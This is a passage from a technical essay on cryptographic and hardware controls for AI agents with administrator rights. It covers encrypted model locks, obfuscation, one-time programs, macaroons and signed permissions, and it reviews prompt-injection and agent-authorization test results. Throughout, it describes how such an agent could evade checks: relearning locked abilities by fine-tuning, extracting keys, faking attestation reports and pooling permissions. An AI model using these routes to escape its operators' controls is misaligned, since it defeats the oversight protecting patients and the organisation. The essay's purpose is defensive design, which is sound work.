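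| Gemma-2-27b | Health | 54.0% to 28.5% | 1.1 points |
| Gemma-2-27b | Health and mathematics | Health 54.0% to 27.0%; mathematics 86.4% to 47.0% | 3.8 points |
| Gemma-2-27b | Health, e-mail and code | Health 54.0% to 21.6%; e-mail 63.0% to 29.4%; code 82.0% to 36.7% | 4.1 points |

Accuracy was zero on every task without a key, but a locked model given a partial key can still roughly predict the next word, so its accuracy can't fall to zero. The researchers say that a model which still predicts more than 35% of code tokens can no longer write meaningful code, but they support this with only one example. They also used the same selection threshold for every task, and a higher threshold for code might have locked the model's coding ability more firmly.

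On a dataset of malicious code, prediction accuracy fell from 59% to 15%, though this again doesn't measure how many working attacks the model could produce. Locking e-mail also helped protect private training data. A technique for recovering personal details from the training e-mails succeeded less than 5% of the time, compared with about 30% before locking.

The attacker in this threat model is the deployer, the customer who runs the model and has full access to the encrypted file and every program around it. Wang and colleagues do not consider an agent that attacks the encryption on its own model. Still, an agent with administrator rights has much the same powers as a dishonest customer, so this threat model fits it better than most do. Rewriting its runtime would not give the hospital's agent the medical neurons, just as it would not give it the cancer records.

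The researchers prove that an attacker cannot read the encrypted neurons or combine the keys for two tasks to unlock a third. The proof assumes that the underlying ciphers are secure and that the model needs some neurons specific to each task to perform it well. It applies only to the weights as the supplier delivered them, and an agent can further train the weights it can read.

### Whether an agent could relearn the ability

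According to Wang and colleagues, an attacker would have to search through $2^{128}$ possible keys to unlock a task. (Their algorithm mentions 64-bit keys, which would be far weaker, but this is probably a slip because AES has no 64-bit version.) The $2^{128}$ estimate is right for recovering the original weights, but an agent needs only the ability to do the task, and might rebuild it by fine-tuning the model (training it on additional examples). Wang and colleagues report no test of this, so the evidence has to come from other kinds of lock.

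Locks that leave the ability in the weights are the easiest to undo. In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) trained models to imitate a much weaker model unless the prompt contained a password. In tasks with long answers, such as writing code, fine-tuning on a single good example without the password often restored most of the hidden performance. Multiple-choice questions took a few hundred examples. Training on one kind of problem could also unlock others, even some that had a different password.

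Unlearning, which retrains a finished model to perform badly on chosen material, has similar problems. In *Erase or Hide?* (2025), models' accuracy on the forgotten material had fallen to zero, but fine-tuning on 10% or 30% of that material restored much of the lost accuracy. *Beyond Forgetting* (2026) reports full recovery from a few relevant examples. Examples from one hazardous field also restored knowledge of another.

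The attacker seems to need suitable examples. *Distance Is Not Enough* (2026) found that relearning was strong when the attacker had the forgotten examples and much weaker with substitutes. Training on unrelated data restored the knowledge in most models in *Erase or Hide?* but failed to restore it in *Beyond Forgetting*. The need for suitable examples offers little protection for code and general medicine, because anyone can find examples online. It would matter more for an ability that depends on a company's private data.

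SecNeuron removes weights instead of retraining them, so the closest comparison is with models trained to keep the ability out of the weights that remain. Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) build such models in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* by adding a small module for each sensitive field before training. Text about virology, for example, always updates the virology module but updates the shared core only some of the time. Removing the module after training removes most of the model's ability in virology.

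Roland and colleagues measure performance by how much training an ordinary model would need to match it. A score of 1 equals an ordinary model trained on everything, and 0.5 equals that model halfway through its training. In an experiment with children's stories, they fine-tuned each model briefly on the subjects it was supposed to lack:

| Method | Score on removed subjects | Score after fine-tuning |
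|---|---|---|
| Modules, with the relevant ones removed | 0.77 | 0.86 |
| Training without the relevant stories | 0.78 | 0.87 |
| Unlearning after training | 0.84 | 0.98 |

So removing modules worked about as well as never teaching the subject, and better than unlearning. Tests on virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and a rare programming language showed the same pattern. However, the fine-tuning in those tests used only about half a million tokens, and the researchers expect partial recovery with more data or computing power, even from models that never saw the material. They also tested no models larger than 5 billion parameters, and did not test how well the modules survive the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant.

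A supplier could combine the two designs by encrypting separately trained modules under SecNeuron's policies. Neither team tried this, but it looks more promising than searching a finished model for medical neurons, because training would already have put most of the medical ability in one module.

Fine-tuning takes skill as well as data, and agents are acquiring that skill. *PostTrainBench* (2026) gives an agent ten hours and one powerful graphics processor to improve a raw model's score on a particular test. The models have 1.7 to 4 billion parameters, and the agent chooses its own methods and training data. In March 2026 the best agent averaged 23.2%, compared with 51.1% for the versions the models' own developers had trained. In *TrainExplorer* (2026), OpenAI's Codex running GPT-5.6 Sol reached 36.2%, and a system of several cooperating agents reached 39.0%. Codex raised the average score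 on a test of short programs from 12.8% to 64.0%, and on a test of medical conversations from 9.5% to 27.4%.

None of these models had a lock, and much of the improvement probably came from drawing out knowledge the raw models already had. The claim that an agent could restore its own encrypted ability is therefore an inference from two sets of results, which show that fine-tuning can undo several kinds of lock and that agents can fine-tune small models. The inference seems strong enough for an operator to plan for this possibility. If the hospital stores the model in the agent's virtual machine and gives the agent a suitable processor, the lock makes medical ability harder to obtain but does not prevent the agent from obtaining it.

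### Other models and released keys

An agent may not need to unlock a model, because the lock covers only that model and the agent can use any other it can reach. The hospital's agent could send a medical question to a chatbot on the internet, or download an unlocked model and run it. Wang and colleagues ran their own experiments on publicly released models. Preventing this requires network controls outside the agent's machine.

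Keeping the model on the provider's servers is simpler, where that is possible. *Locket* (He, Duddu and Asokan, 2025) proposes a system in which the provider attaches small sets of extra weights that make the model refuse tasks a customer has not paid for. Prompts designed to get around the refusals succeeded less than 5% of the time. The paper acknowledges that users with access to the weights of earlier locked models could reactivate the features by fine-tuning. Locket's customers never get access to the weights, so the lock depends on the provider's control of its servers.

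As with encrypted records, a supplier cannot take back what a released key has already decrypted. Wang and colleagues suggest that a household device could use a short key exchange to switch off certain tasks when a child uses it. The device must then delete the neurons it has already decrypted, but altered software can keep them. *CryptoTensors* (2025), a file format that encrypts each weight matrix, has the same problem because it decrypts the weights with ordinary software on the user's computer. An agent that runs this software can save the decrypted weights.

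Some designs release less to the user. With *LoREnc* (2026), an authorised user obtains keys from a secure environment and can run a customised model, but never receives the original model it was based on. The customised weights must still be on the user's device while it runs them. SecNeuron proposes keeping the keys and the partly decrypted model in a trusted execution environment, which would prevent an administrator from accessing either.

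Agents can also pool their permissions. If one agent has the keys for code and another has the keys for medicine, they can assemble a model that does both. ABE prevents them from combining their keys to decrypt a third group of neurons that neither may access, but it doesn't prevent them from sharing the neurons each is allowed to decrypt. Wang and colleagues leave such sharing to be handled by the operator's policy or by protected hardware.

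### Why software cannot bind whoever runs it

These weaknesses follow from a general argument that applies to any program, whether or not it contains a language model:

1. Whoever controls a computer can read what a program stores and computes on it. They can also copy the program, alter it and run it again from an earlier copy.
2. A check is a set of instructions in the program, so they can make a copy without those instructions.
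3. A limit on use depends on a number that the program stores, so they can save a copy before the first use and go back to it afterwards.
4. An agent with administrator rights controls the machine it runs on.

So no check or limit made only of software on that machine can bind the agent. The hospital's agent doesn't need control of the hypervisor to get around one. PortSwigger's *Authentication idea advanced but not yet fulfilled* points out that a user can copy a program meant to run only once onto several virtual machines and give each copy a different input. An agent can start such virtual machines inside its own.

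Encryption avoids the argument by withholding a key instead of performing a check. This works well for things the agent should never use, such as other departments' records. But many permissions let an agent use something under certain conditions. Suppose the hospital signs all its software with one key and wants the agent to sign test releases but not production releases. If it gives the agent a program that contains the key and signs only files marked "test", then by the first premise the agent can extract the key and sign any file.

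Fully homomorphic encryption does not solve this, because the signature would come out encrypted and someone with another key would have to decrypt it. The hospital needs a program that the agent can run but not understand.

### The limits of obfuscation

Obfuscation rewrites a program so that it does the same job but is hard to read. Ideally, the result would have the virtual black-box property, which means that whatever an efficient algorithm can work out from the obfuscated code, another could work out just by submitting inputs to the original program and looking at the outputs. An obfuscator with this property would defeat the first premise, since reading the signing program would be no more useful than running it.

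Barak and co-authors proved in 2001 that no obfuscator can do this for all programs. Their argument uses two programs with two long random strings, $\alpha$ and $\beta$, hidden inside them:

- Program $C$ returns $\beta$ if its input is $\alpha$, and returns 0 for every other input.
- Program $D$ takes another program as its input, runs it on $\alpha$, and returns 1 if the result is $\beta$. Otherwise it returns 0.

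Someone who has the code of both programs can give $C$ to $D$ as an input and get 1. This works however thoroughly $C$ has been obfuscated, because obfuscation does not change what $C$ does. Someone with only black-box access has no code to give to $D$ and practically no chance of guessing $\alpha$, so to them $C$ looks the same as a program that always returns 0. The obfuscated code therefore reveals something that black-box access does not. If $D$ returned a secret key instead of 1, anyone with the code would obtain the key. The proof then combines the two programs into one.

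These programs are artificial, and the theorem doesn't show that every useful program resists obfuscation. *Obfuscation as Instruction Decorrelation* (2024) notes that cryptographers can obfuscate some simple programs, such as point functions, which respond to a single input, as a password check does. But according to *On Quantum Obfuscation* (2016), Barak and co-authors also ruled out some of the most desirable applications. For example, no general method can obfuscate a secret-key cipher's encryption program so that anyone can encrypt with it but only the key's owner can decrypt.

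A weaker form of obfuscation, called indistinguishability obfuscation, may be enough. It requires only that, if two programs of the same size always give the same outputs, nobody can efficiently tell which one was obfuscated. Jain, Lin and Sahai showed in 2021 how to construct it from assumptions that cryptographers consider well founded. This was a major theoretical result, but the construction is far too slow for everyday use.

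The weaker form does not guarantee that the signing key stays hidden. *On Secure and Usable Program Obfuscation* (2017) describes a related notion, best-possible obfuscation, in which the obfuscated code leaks no more than any other program of similar size that does the same job. A best-possible obfuscator therefore conceals the key if, and only if, some such version of the signing program would conceal it. Cryptographers can use indistinguishability obfuscation to protect keys in specially designed programs, but they need a separate proof for each design.

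In *The Impossibility of Obfuscation with Auxiliary Input or a Universal Simulator*, Bitansky, Canetti and colleagues (2014) proved that if the weaker form, indistinguishability obfuscation, exists for all circuits, then the stronger form, black-box obfuscation, is impossible for whole families of useful programs. These include encryption and signature programs that generate their random numbers in a common way. The result applies when an attacker may have certain additional information about the family of programs, and assuming this is a reasonable precaution against an agent that can read widely.

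Even perfect black-box obfuscation would not affect the third premise. The agent could still copy the signing program, run it a million times and pass it to other agents without learning the key.

### Programs that run only once

Goldwasser, Kalai and Rothblum (2008), in *One-Time Programs*, asked how little hardware is needed to impose such a limit. A one-time program lets its holder compute a function $f$ on one input $x$ of their choice, and reveals nothing about $f$ beyond the result $f(x)$. The holder can read and alter all of the software. Only a very simple device, called a one-time memory, has to resist tampering.

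The device stores two keys, $k_0$ and $k_1$, and a marker that starts at 0. When the user asks for one of the keys, the device checks the marker. If the marker is 0, the device changes it to 1 and releases that key. If the marker is 1, the device returns an error, so the user never receives the other key.

Goldwasser and colleagues call this self-destruction. They considered having the device erase both keys, but preferred a device that never touches the unused key, because side channels such as power consumption can leak the data that hardware handles. The only physical assumptions in their security argument are that memory the device never accesses does not leak and that nobody can tamper with the marker.

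To turn these devices into a program, the hospital first expresses the function as a circuit of simple logic gates. It then applies Yao's method of garbled circuits, which gives every wire in the circuit two random keys, one meaning 0 and the other meaning 1. For an AND gate with input wires $a$ and $b$ and output wire $c$, it encrypts four entries:

| Keys needed to open the entry | Key inside |
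|---|---|
| $a_0$ and $b_0$ | $c_0$ |
| $a_0$ and $b_1$ | $c_0$ |
| $a_1$ and $b_0$ | $c_0$ |
| $a_1$ and $b_1$ | $c_1$ |

The hospital shuffles the entries. An agent with $a_1$ and $b_0$ can open one of them to get $c_0$, without learning what the other entries contain. It works through the circuit this way until it reaches the result.

Each bit of the input has its own one-time memory, which holds the two keys for that bit. To run the program on the input 1011, the agent requests the key for 1 from the first device, the key for 0 from the second, and the keys for 1 from the third and fourth. It can evaluate the circuit repeatedly with these keys, but it always gets the same answer. To run the program on 1010, it would need the fourth device's other key, which the device will not release. Copying the software does not let the agent try a second input, because it cannot copy the devices.

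The standard security proof for garbled circuits assumes that the user chooses the whole input in advance. An agent could instead open the devices one at a time and choose each input bit based on what it has seen so far. Goldwasser and colleagues therefore add a random bit to each device, which the device releases whichever key the agent requests. Together these bits mask the circuit's output, so the agent cannot read the output until it has used every device and thereby fixed its whole input.

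The hospital could now give its agent a program that takes the fingerprint of a file, adds the words "test release" and signs the combination. Even if the agent rewrote its entire runtime, it could use the program to sign only one file, and could not use it to sign a production release. It would need twenty programs to make twenty signatures. Goldwasser and colleagues describe a similar arrangement that lets an assistant sign and decrypt e-mails dated September 2008 while the key's owner is on holiday. These programs need no clock because the date is part of what they sign.

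The drawback is size. A 256-bit fingerprint requires 256 one-time memories for each signature, and the garbled circuit is at least roughly as large as the number of steps in the program's longest run. This might be tolerable for a signature, but not for a language model. An older design by Goldreich and Ostrovsky keeps the program small by running every step on a shielded processor with a counter, but this makes the protected hardware more complicated and more exposed to side channels. Goldwasser and colleagues show that a design with both a small program and simple hardware would solve a major open problem in cryptography.

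With a one-time program, the agent can change nearly everything on its machine. The trusted computing base contains only the markers and the unread keys. Software cannot replace them, because it can always be restored from an earlier copy. *One-Time Programs* (2022), a blog post about later research that shares the original paper's title, says that even this modest hardware was missing in practice. The researchers asked whether the secure chips already in phones and cloud services could be used instead.

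## Signed permissions and what other systems will accept

The hospital's agent can rewrite every check on its own machine, but most of the actions that worry the hospital happen on other machines. Ward computers install the production releases, and the records server provides the records. If these machines require proof of permission before they act, the agent gains nothing by changing its own software. It can still build a harmful release, label it "production" and send it to every ward, but the ward computers will not install it without a valid production signature.

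A signer makes a digital signature with a private key, and anyone can check it with the matching public key, which can't be used to make new signatures. The trusted computing base consists of the ward computers, their copies of the public key, and the machine that holds the private key. The agent's runtime isn't part of it, but it would be if the hospital also asked the agent to maintain the ward computers, because the agent could then replace the installer or the public key.

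### Permission tokens

The access table from Anderson's time can be stored in two ways. The machine that guards a resource can keep a list of who may use it, or each user can hold a permission token for each thing they may use. *Programming Semantics for Multiprogrammed Computations* (Dennis and Van Horn, 1965) described the second method for computers that several people share. Each token, called a capability, identifies an object, such as a block of memory, and the operations its holder may perform on it. The core of the operating system keeps each program's capabilities in a protected list. The program can use the entries but can't write new ones.

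An agent that administers the operating system could edit such a list. Between machines, cryptography takes over the operating system's role, and the token becomes a string of data that the agent can store, read and copy but not forge.

Most tokens on the web are bearer tokens, which work for whoever presents them. Examples include login cookies, API keys and private links to shared photographs. A thief who copies one from a log file has the same access as its owner. A key-bound token names a public key, and its user must sign each request with the matching private key, so the token alone is useless to a thief. But an agent can still give both the token and the private key to another agent, unless the key is in a device that never releases it.

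### A macaroon for test releases

*Macaroons* (Birgisson, Politz and colleagues, 2014) introduced a bearer token that any holder can restrict further. The token relies on HMAC, a function that computes a short code from a key and a message. Without the key, nobody can feasibly compute the code for a new message or work back from the code to the key.

Suppose the hospital's signing server holds the keys for both test and production releases, and the agent has to ask it for each signature. The server chooses a secret root key $k$ and computes three codes:

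$$s_0 = \text{HMAC}(k, \text{identifier})$$
$$s_1 = \text{HMAC}(s_0, \text{"test releases only"})$$
$$s_2 = \text{HMAC}(s_1, \text{"expires 18:00"})$$

The identifier is a random number that the server uses to look up which root key it used. Each code is the key for the next line. The agent receives the identifier, the two restrictions in plain text and the last code, $s_2$. It never receives $k$, $s_0$ or $s_1$.

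To get a signature, the agent sends this macaroon to the server with the file. The server recomputes the chain from $k$ and checks that it ends in $s_2$. It then compares each restriction with the request, using its own clock for the time limit. This avoids a problem with attribute-based encryption, where the agent controlled the only clock the decryption program could use.

To remove the expiry time, the agent would have to present a macaroon that ends in $s_1$. It has only $s_2$, and recovering $s_1$ from it would mean breaking HMAC. Changing "18:00" to "23:00" also requires $s_1$, and removing "test releases only" requires $s_0$. The agent can add the line "expires 23:00", but this has no effect, because the server accepts a macaroon only if every restriction holds.

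Adding a real restriction requires only $s_2$. The agent might start a subagent, a second agent that does part of its work, to deal with the software for the cardiology displays. It computes

$$s_3 = \text{HMAC}(s_2, \text{"cardiology displays only"})$$

and gives the subagent the identifier, the three restrictions and $s_3$. The subagent can't recover $s_2$, so it can't return to the wider permission. The signing server can check the longer chain with the same root key, and the agent didn't have to contact it to make the new token.

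This protects an agent from its subagents, but it doesn't protect the hospital from the agent, which could hand over $s_2$. A narrow token also carries little information about the first agent's goal. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) warns that small misunderstandings can spread through a long chain of agents if each one carries out any request that doesn't break a fixed rule.

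### Approval from another service

A macaroon can also require evidence from a third party. If the hospital wants its release manager to approve each day's signing, the procedure is as follows:

1. The signing server chooses a new key $r$ and adds a restriction that contains two encrypted copies of it. The approval service can open the first copy, which comes with the condition "the release manager has approved". The second copy is encrypted under $s_2$, which the server can recompute.
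2. The server adds this restriction to the chain and gives the agent only the resulting code, so the agent can't open either copy.
3. The agent sends the first copy to the approval service. If the manager has approved, the service uses $r$ to make a second macaroon, which might be valid for only a few minutes.
4. The agent binds the second macaroon to the first and sends both to the signing server, which recovers $r$ and checks them. The binding stops any other service that receives the second macaroon from reusing it.

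The hospital must add this restriction before the agent receives the macaroon. Whoever adds it knows $r$, so an agent that added it could write its own approval.

The hospital can use the same method to withdraw a permission, which was difficult with attribute-based encryption. The approval service stops issuing new macaroons, and the agent's access ends when the last one expires. Birgisson and colleagues also suggest tokens that last only seconds, which is practical because HMACs are so quick to compute.

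The main drawback of macaroons is that checking them requires the root key, which can also be used to forge them. The hospital can't have its ward computers check macaroons, because anyone who broke into one of those computers could issue new permissions. It needs both macaroons and public-key signatures. The agent shows a macaroon to the signing server, and the ward computers check the server's signature. According to Birgisson and colleagues, the only real advantages of macaroons over earlier public-key certificate systems are efficiency and ease of adoption.

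Madden (2024) lists the lack of a standard as a reason not to use macaroons. He also shows how to combine them with OAuth, a widely used framework for giving applications limited access to accounts, and includes a restriction that binds a token to a key. A draft at the IETF, which develops internet standards, describes how existing standards such as OAuth could cover AI agents without a new protocol.

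### Signatures that prove a permission without a name

An attribute-based signature shows only that the signer satisfies a policy, whereas an ordinary signature reveals which key made it and often who made it. As with attribute-based encryption, an authority gives each person or agent a private key for a set of attributes. The signer chooses a policy that those attributes satisfy, such as "(cardiology AND on-call) OR auditor", and signs a message under it. Anyone with the authority's public parameters can check the signature and learn that one key holder satisfied the policy, but not who it was or whether the signer was an auditor. Two key holders can't combine their attributes to make a signature that neither could make alone.

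These signatures could block the invented blood tests that encryption alone lets through. If readers accept only records signed under "laboratory staff", the agent can't forge an acceptable record without a "laboratory staff" key.

Policy-based signatures restrict the message instead of the signer. The authority issues a key for a particular policy, and that key can sign only messages that the policy permits. One way to build them uses zero-knowledge proofs, which convince a checker that a statement is true without revealing anything else:

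1. The authority signs the policy "test releases only" and gives the agent the signed policy as its key.
2. To sign a file, the agent produces a zero-knowledge proof that it holds a policy signed by the authority and that this policy permits the file.
3. The receiving computer checks the proof with the authority's public key. It doesn't learn what the policy is.

The agent can't prove this for a production release, because the statement would be false. This key works only for test releases, so the agent can safely read and copy it, unlike the signing program that the hospital would have had to obfuscate.

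However, the receiving computers have to support the new kind of signature, and a hospital with two kinds of release could more easily use two ordinary key pairs. Policy-based signatures are more attractive when there are many policies or the policies are secret. Anonymity also has a drawback for the hospital, which will want to know which agent signed a faulty release.

### A zero-knowledge proof for each request

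A token grants a class of actions, and the receiving system still has to decide whether a specific request falls within that class. Llambí-Morillas and Fernández-Fernández (2026), in *Cryptographically verifiable authorization for autonomous AI agents*, propose that the agent prove that each request does. They hypothesize that a single proof can tie together the agent, the request, the circumstances and the policy while keeping the agent's private attributes secret.

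Their prototype tests part of this. The agent sends a gateway, the server that grants or refuses permission, four public values: its identifier $id$, a hash $h$ of its plan, a number $n$ that it may use only once, and a time $t$. It then proves in zero knowledge that it knows a secret key $sk$, a random number $\rho$, a set of attributes and a plan such that

$$\text{Poseidon}(sk, \rho) = id, \quad \text{SHA256}(plan) = h, \quad P(attributes, plan) = 1.$$

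Poseidon and SHA256 are hash functions, and $P$ is the policy. The first condition prevents another agent from using the proof under its own name. The second prevents anyone from attaching the proof to a different plan, and the third requires the plan to be allowed. The gateway also checks that it hasn't seen $n$ before and that $t$ is recent.

In 20 runs on a desktop processor, the agent's software took an average of 62 milliseconds to prepare the values and 352 milliseconds to make the proof. The gateway took 309 milliseconds to check the 805-byte proof. These times include starting a new program for every step, so a service that stays running should be faster. All 20 runs used the same small policy. Proofs take longer to make for more complex policies, but the checking time stays roughly constant.

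The prototype supports only part of the hypothesis. It omits the circumstances of the request, and its public values don't show which version of the policy the agent used. Changing the policy means rebuilding the proof system. Its Groth16 proofs need a trusted setup and would not withstand a quantum computer. No independent expert has audited the code that defines the proof.

The three conditions don't require an authority to have signed the attributes. An agent that controls its own software makes the proof itself, so it could enter whatever attributes the policy demands. A design for untrusted agents would need a fourth condition, that the attributes carry the authority's signature. Attribute-based signatures already include this condition.

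The second problem is that the proof system has only 531 arithmetic constraints, while computing SHA-256 inside such a proof normally takes tens of thousands. The prototype therefore probably computes the hash outside the proof, in which case the proof doesn't show that the approved plan and the hashed plan are the same.

Even a complete version would prove only that a request is permitted. Llambí-Morillas and Fernández-Fernández stress that the agent could get approval for one plan and carry out another, or that the situation could change between the check and the action. They suggest additional evidence from protected hardware. These risks are smaller when the machine that checks the request also performs it. For example, the hospital's signing server can hash the file it receives, compare the result with $h$ and sign that same file.

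The hospital has little reason to hide its own agent's attributes from its own server, so an ordinary signed request would work and be simpler. Zero-knowledge proofs suit requests between organisations that don't want to reveal their staff roles or internal policies to each other.

### Agent Trust Infrastructure

Requests from other organisations raise a more basic problem, because the receiver may not know whose agent is calling or what software it runs. Nguyen and Husain (2026), in *Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)*, combine five existing techniques to deal with this:

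- **Identity.** Each agent has a key pair and signs its requests. Its identifier is a hash of its public key.
- **Trust.** Each organisation runs a certificate authority that vouches only for its own agents. The receiver checks the signature and expiry date of the agent's certificate, and can block an entire partner organisation.
- **Attestation.** Before an agent runs, the system compares its model, tools and system prompt (its standing instructions) with an approved version.
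- **Policy.** Fixed rules apply to each tool call. One organisation's agent may read another's records but not change them, for example.
- **Accountability.** A signed log records the permitted actions. Each entry contains a hash of the one before it, which exposes later edits.

Nguyen and Husain simulated eight organisations, each with a team of five agents for tasks such as admissions and financial aid. They tested 14 attacks in two of the organisations. They ran most attacks 75 times, using five language models, five wordings and three repetitions. A panel of language models then judged whether the system had stopped each attack.

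| Attack | Stopped without checks | Stopped with all checks |
|---|---|---|
| An outsider without a key asks for a student's grades | 20% | 100% |
| A caller uses an expired certificate | 54% | 100% |
| Someone replaces the agent's model | 0% | 100% |
| Someone alters the agent's system prompt | 27% | 100% |
| A caller resubmits a transaction that is already complete | 15% | 75% |
| One organisation tells another to change its own records | 15% | 71% |
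| A document contains hidden instructions | 51% | 52% |
| A request combines private data from two offices | 31% | 32% |

Overall, the share of attacks stopped rose from 43% to 84%. For three of the attacks, the researchers measured only some combinations of checks and inferred the other results. For the 11 attacks they measured with every combination, the share rose from 40% to 80%. Normal tasks succeeded about as often with the checks (92%) as without them (91%), and the checks took about 174 microseconds per request.

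Without the checks, an attack failed only if the model refused to cooperate, and refusal rates varied widely. One model stopped 93% of the attacks that used hidden instructions, and two others stopped none. The checks on keys and certificates gave the same result for every model, which is their main advantage. Some of the smaller changes mean little, because results for attacks that none of the checks addressed still varied by 10 to 25 percentage points between tests. The five models, which included GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3 Haiku, were much weaker than the leading models of 2026, so the refusal rates may not apply to current agents.

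The two results in the seventies came from rules that covered only some routes. The rule against changing another organisation's records applied only if the agent called a particular database tool. The rule against repeated transactions relied on a transaction number, which some models left out. A hospital has the same problem if its ward computers require a signature for software from the network but install anything from a USB stick. It has to place the check at the resource, close every other route to it, and revoke any old password that still works on one.

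Blockchains, shared ledgers that many computers maintain under common rules, come close to this ideal for the assets they record. *Toward Web 4.0* (Xia, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents a formal model in which agents can affect the ledger only by submitting transactions, and an invalid transaction changes nothing. Standards for agents are still immature. Only two of the 13 Ethereum standards that directly concern AI agents had reached final status. A ledger also cannot control what an agent does outside it, such as handling an e-mail or a patient's record.

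There is a different reason to be cautious about the perfect scores for altered models and prompts. In the simulation, the check ran in the same process as the agent. In the software that Nguyen and Husain released separately, the computer running the calling agent reports the agent's model, tools and prompt, and the receiver compares this report with the approved version. If the hospital's agent changed its prompt, it could keep reporting the old prompt's hash, and the report would still carry a valid signature because the agent can use the signing key.

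The signature shows who made the report, not whether it is true. Furno and Loia likewise point out that a system can authenticate observers and still receive false reports from them. Nguyen and Husain acknowledge that their system can't detect false reports from a compromised host. They suggest hardware attestation as a remedy, though their prototype doesn't include it.

The log has similar limits. Someone could delete the most recent entries without the log showing it, and anyone with the organisation's signing key could write a false history. The hospital would have to keep both the log and the signing key away from the agent.

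### The confused deputy

A request can carry a valid token and still do something the person behind it has no right to do. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) describes an incident at Tymshare, a company that rented out time on shared computers. Customers used a compiler, a program that translates code into a form the machine can run. The compiler recorded statistics in its own directory, so the company let it write to any file there. The same directory held the company's billing records. Customers could name a file to receive debugging information, and one named the billing file. The compiler overwrote the bills because it had permission to write to that file, even though the customer did not.

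The compiler had authority from two sources, the company and the customer, and could not specify which one it was using. Nobody had forged a permission or got past a check. Hardy and his colleagues added a command that let a program choose between the two sources, but some programs soon needed more than two. The rule for opening a file eventually contained fourteen "ands" and "ors".

Capabilities offered a simpler solution. The compiler writes to the statistics file using a capability from the company, and to the debugging file using one from the customer. A customer who has no right to change the billing file can't supply a capability for it, and a file name alone no longer grants access.

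The hospital's agent is a deputy too. It is allowed to read cardiology records and e-mail staff. Suppose a clerk in the billing department, who is not allowed to see medical records, asks it to send a patient's file "to test the mail system". If the agent complies, the records server and the mail server each receive a valid token from an agent acting within its permissions. Hardy's solution would require the clerk to supply a token for the file, and the agent to use that token instead of its own.

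This works well for a compiler because its code determines which capability it uses for each file. But a language model that holds several tokens may choose the wrong one, and a persuasive message can influence its choice. Rajani, Garg and Rezk (2016), in *On access control, capabilities, their equivalence, and confused deputy attacks*, relate the problem to information-flow integrity, which concerns whether untrusted input can influence protected data. On this view, separating the tokens isn't enough if the clerk's message can still determine how the agent uses its own tokens.

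A receiving system can help by checking where a request began. ATI's rule against changing another organisation's records does this, and in one recorded run it stopped a confused deputy. One organisation told another to mark a student as graduated, and the second organisation's agent tried to do so with its own authority. The rule blocked the change because the request had started elsewhere. But an agent that has rewritten its own software can present the clerk's request as its own. The hospital can then limit the damage only by giving the agent less authority, such as a token for one patient's record during one repair.

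### Permitted actions that do harm together

A series of actions can also cause harm even when each one is permitted. An agent can move confidential information out of the organisation by reading a document, summarising it, putting the summary in an archive, creating a link to the archive and e-mailing the link. Three small payments can together exceed a daily budget even if each is within it.

A server that considers each request separately can't detect this. It could instead work out what the state would be after the action and refuse if that state breaks a rule. Xia and colleagues include this idea in their formal model, where a user's instructions become conditions on the state of the ledger after a series of transactions. Rules about effects can also govern an agent's changes to its own software.

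A developer tested the approach in a pilot with simulated e-mail, server, code and payment accounts. The pilot paired four attacks with four similar but legitimate tasks, and ran all eight under three policies, which makes 24 runs:

| Policy | Attacks that succeeded | Legitimate tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| Forward every request | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 |
| Check each request separately | 3 of 4 | 4 of 4 |
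| Check the resulting state | 0 of 4 | 4 of 4 |

Under the second policy, the model abandoned the fourth attack on its own, so checking requests separately blocked none of the four. The third policy blocked all four. The pilot is much too small to establish a success rate. It used one inexpensive model, and the same person designed the attacks and the defence. But it shows that the two kinds of check can give different results on the same tasks.

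Applying this in a hospital would be harder than in a simulation. The agent reads patient records through the records server and sends e-mail through the mail server, so the two servers need a shared history that the agent can't edit. Neither server can monitor what happens to a record on the agent's own machine, where the agent could rewrite it so thoroughly that a filter would no longer detect it. The mail server could block all of the agent's external e-mail once the agent has read any record, but that would also stop legitimate messages.

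Nguyen and Husain had the same problem with requests that combined private data from two offices. Legitimate tasks sometimes needed the same data, so their system allowed these requests and flagged them in the log for a person to review.

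## Keys and usage limits held in hardware

A signed permission is only as secure as the private key behind it. If the hospital keeps its production key in an ordinary file, anyone who copies the file can sign production releases on any computer. Each ward computer will accept those releases until the hospital replaces the public key on it. A hardware keystore prevents such copying by signing on request without releasing the key in readable form.

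Three kinds are common. A hardware security module (HSM) is a tamper-resistant unit, usually in a data centre, that many servers can share. A Trusted Platform Module (TPM) is a small chip in most modern PCs and servers. A smart card holds one person's keys and normally asks for a PIN, and USB security keys such as the YubiKey work in much the same way. The procedure is similar for all of them:

1. The device generates a key pair and gives out only the public key.
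2. A program on the computer receives a handle, a number that refers to the private key but reveals nothing about it.
3. To sign a file, the program sends the device the handle and a hash of the file.
4. The device computes the signature internally and returns it.

### Theft and misuse

A keystore device prevents anyone from stealing the key but not from misusing it, though people often treat these two protections as one. In step 3 the device receives a handle and a short hash, which don't show whether the release is for testing or production. The device also can't determine whether the request came from the hospital's signing program or from an agent that has rewritten that program.

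Protecting the key from theft is still useful, because the agent can't pass it to another agent or keep using it after the hospital disconnects the device. But signatures the agent has already made remain valid. Sambrook and Sovio (2026), in *Hardware Keystores for AI Agent Signing Workflows*, measured 341 milliseconds per signature on a TPM. At that speed, an agent with unrestricted access for an hour could sign more than 10,000 files and save the signatures for later.

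Sambrook and Sovio regard this as a confused deputy problem, with the keystore as the deputy. They therefore put four layers of checks in front of the device, which is the fifth layer:

- **Identity.** The operator registers the agent in advance, with its public key and a list of the tools it may use. An unregistered program can't open a session.
- **Session.** The agent exchanges a one-time key for an encrypted token. The token fixes the permitted tools, the number of signatures, the expiry time and the user's exact request before the agent reads any outside material. In the tests, a session allowed 15 signatures and lasted five minutes.
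- **Fixed rules.** Ordinary code checks the tool, the number of signatures so far and the file's hash. If the agent has fetched a web page during the session, a person must approve the signature.
- **Judgement.** A second language model compares the user's request with the name and size of the file and a few other details. It never sees the document itself, so text in the document can't influence it directly. It can approve the request, block it or refer it to a person.
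- **Hardware.** The device signs and returns only the signature.

The most important check is the hash. Before the agent starts, the operator computes $h^* = \text{SHA256}(\text{approved file})$ and registers it with the system. When the agent later asks for a signature on a file $m$, the system refuses unless

$$\text{SHA256}(m) = h^*.$$

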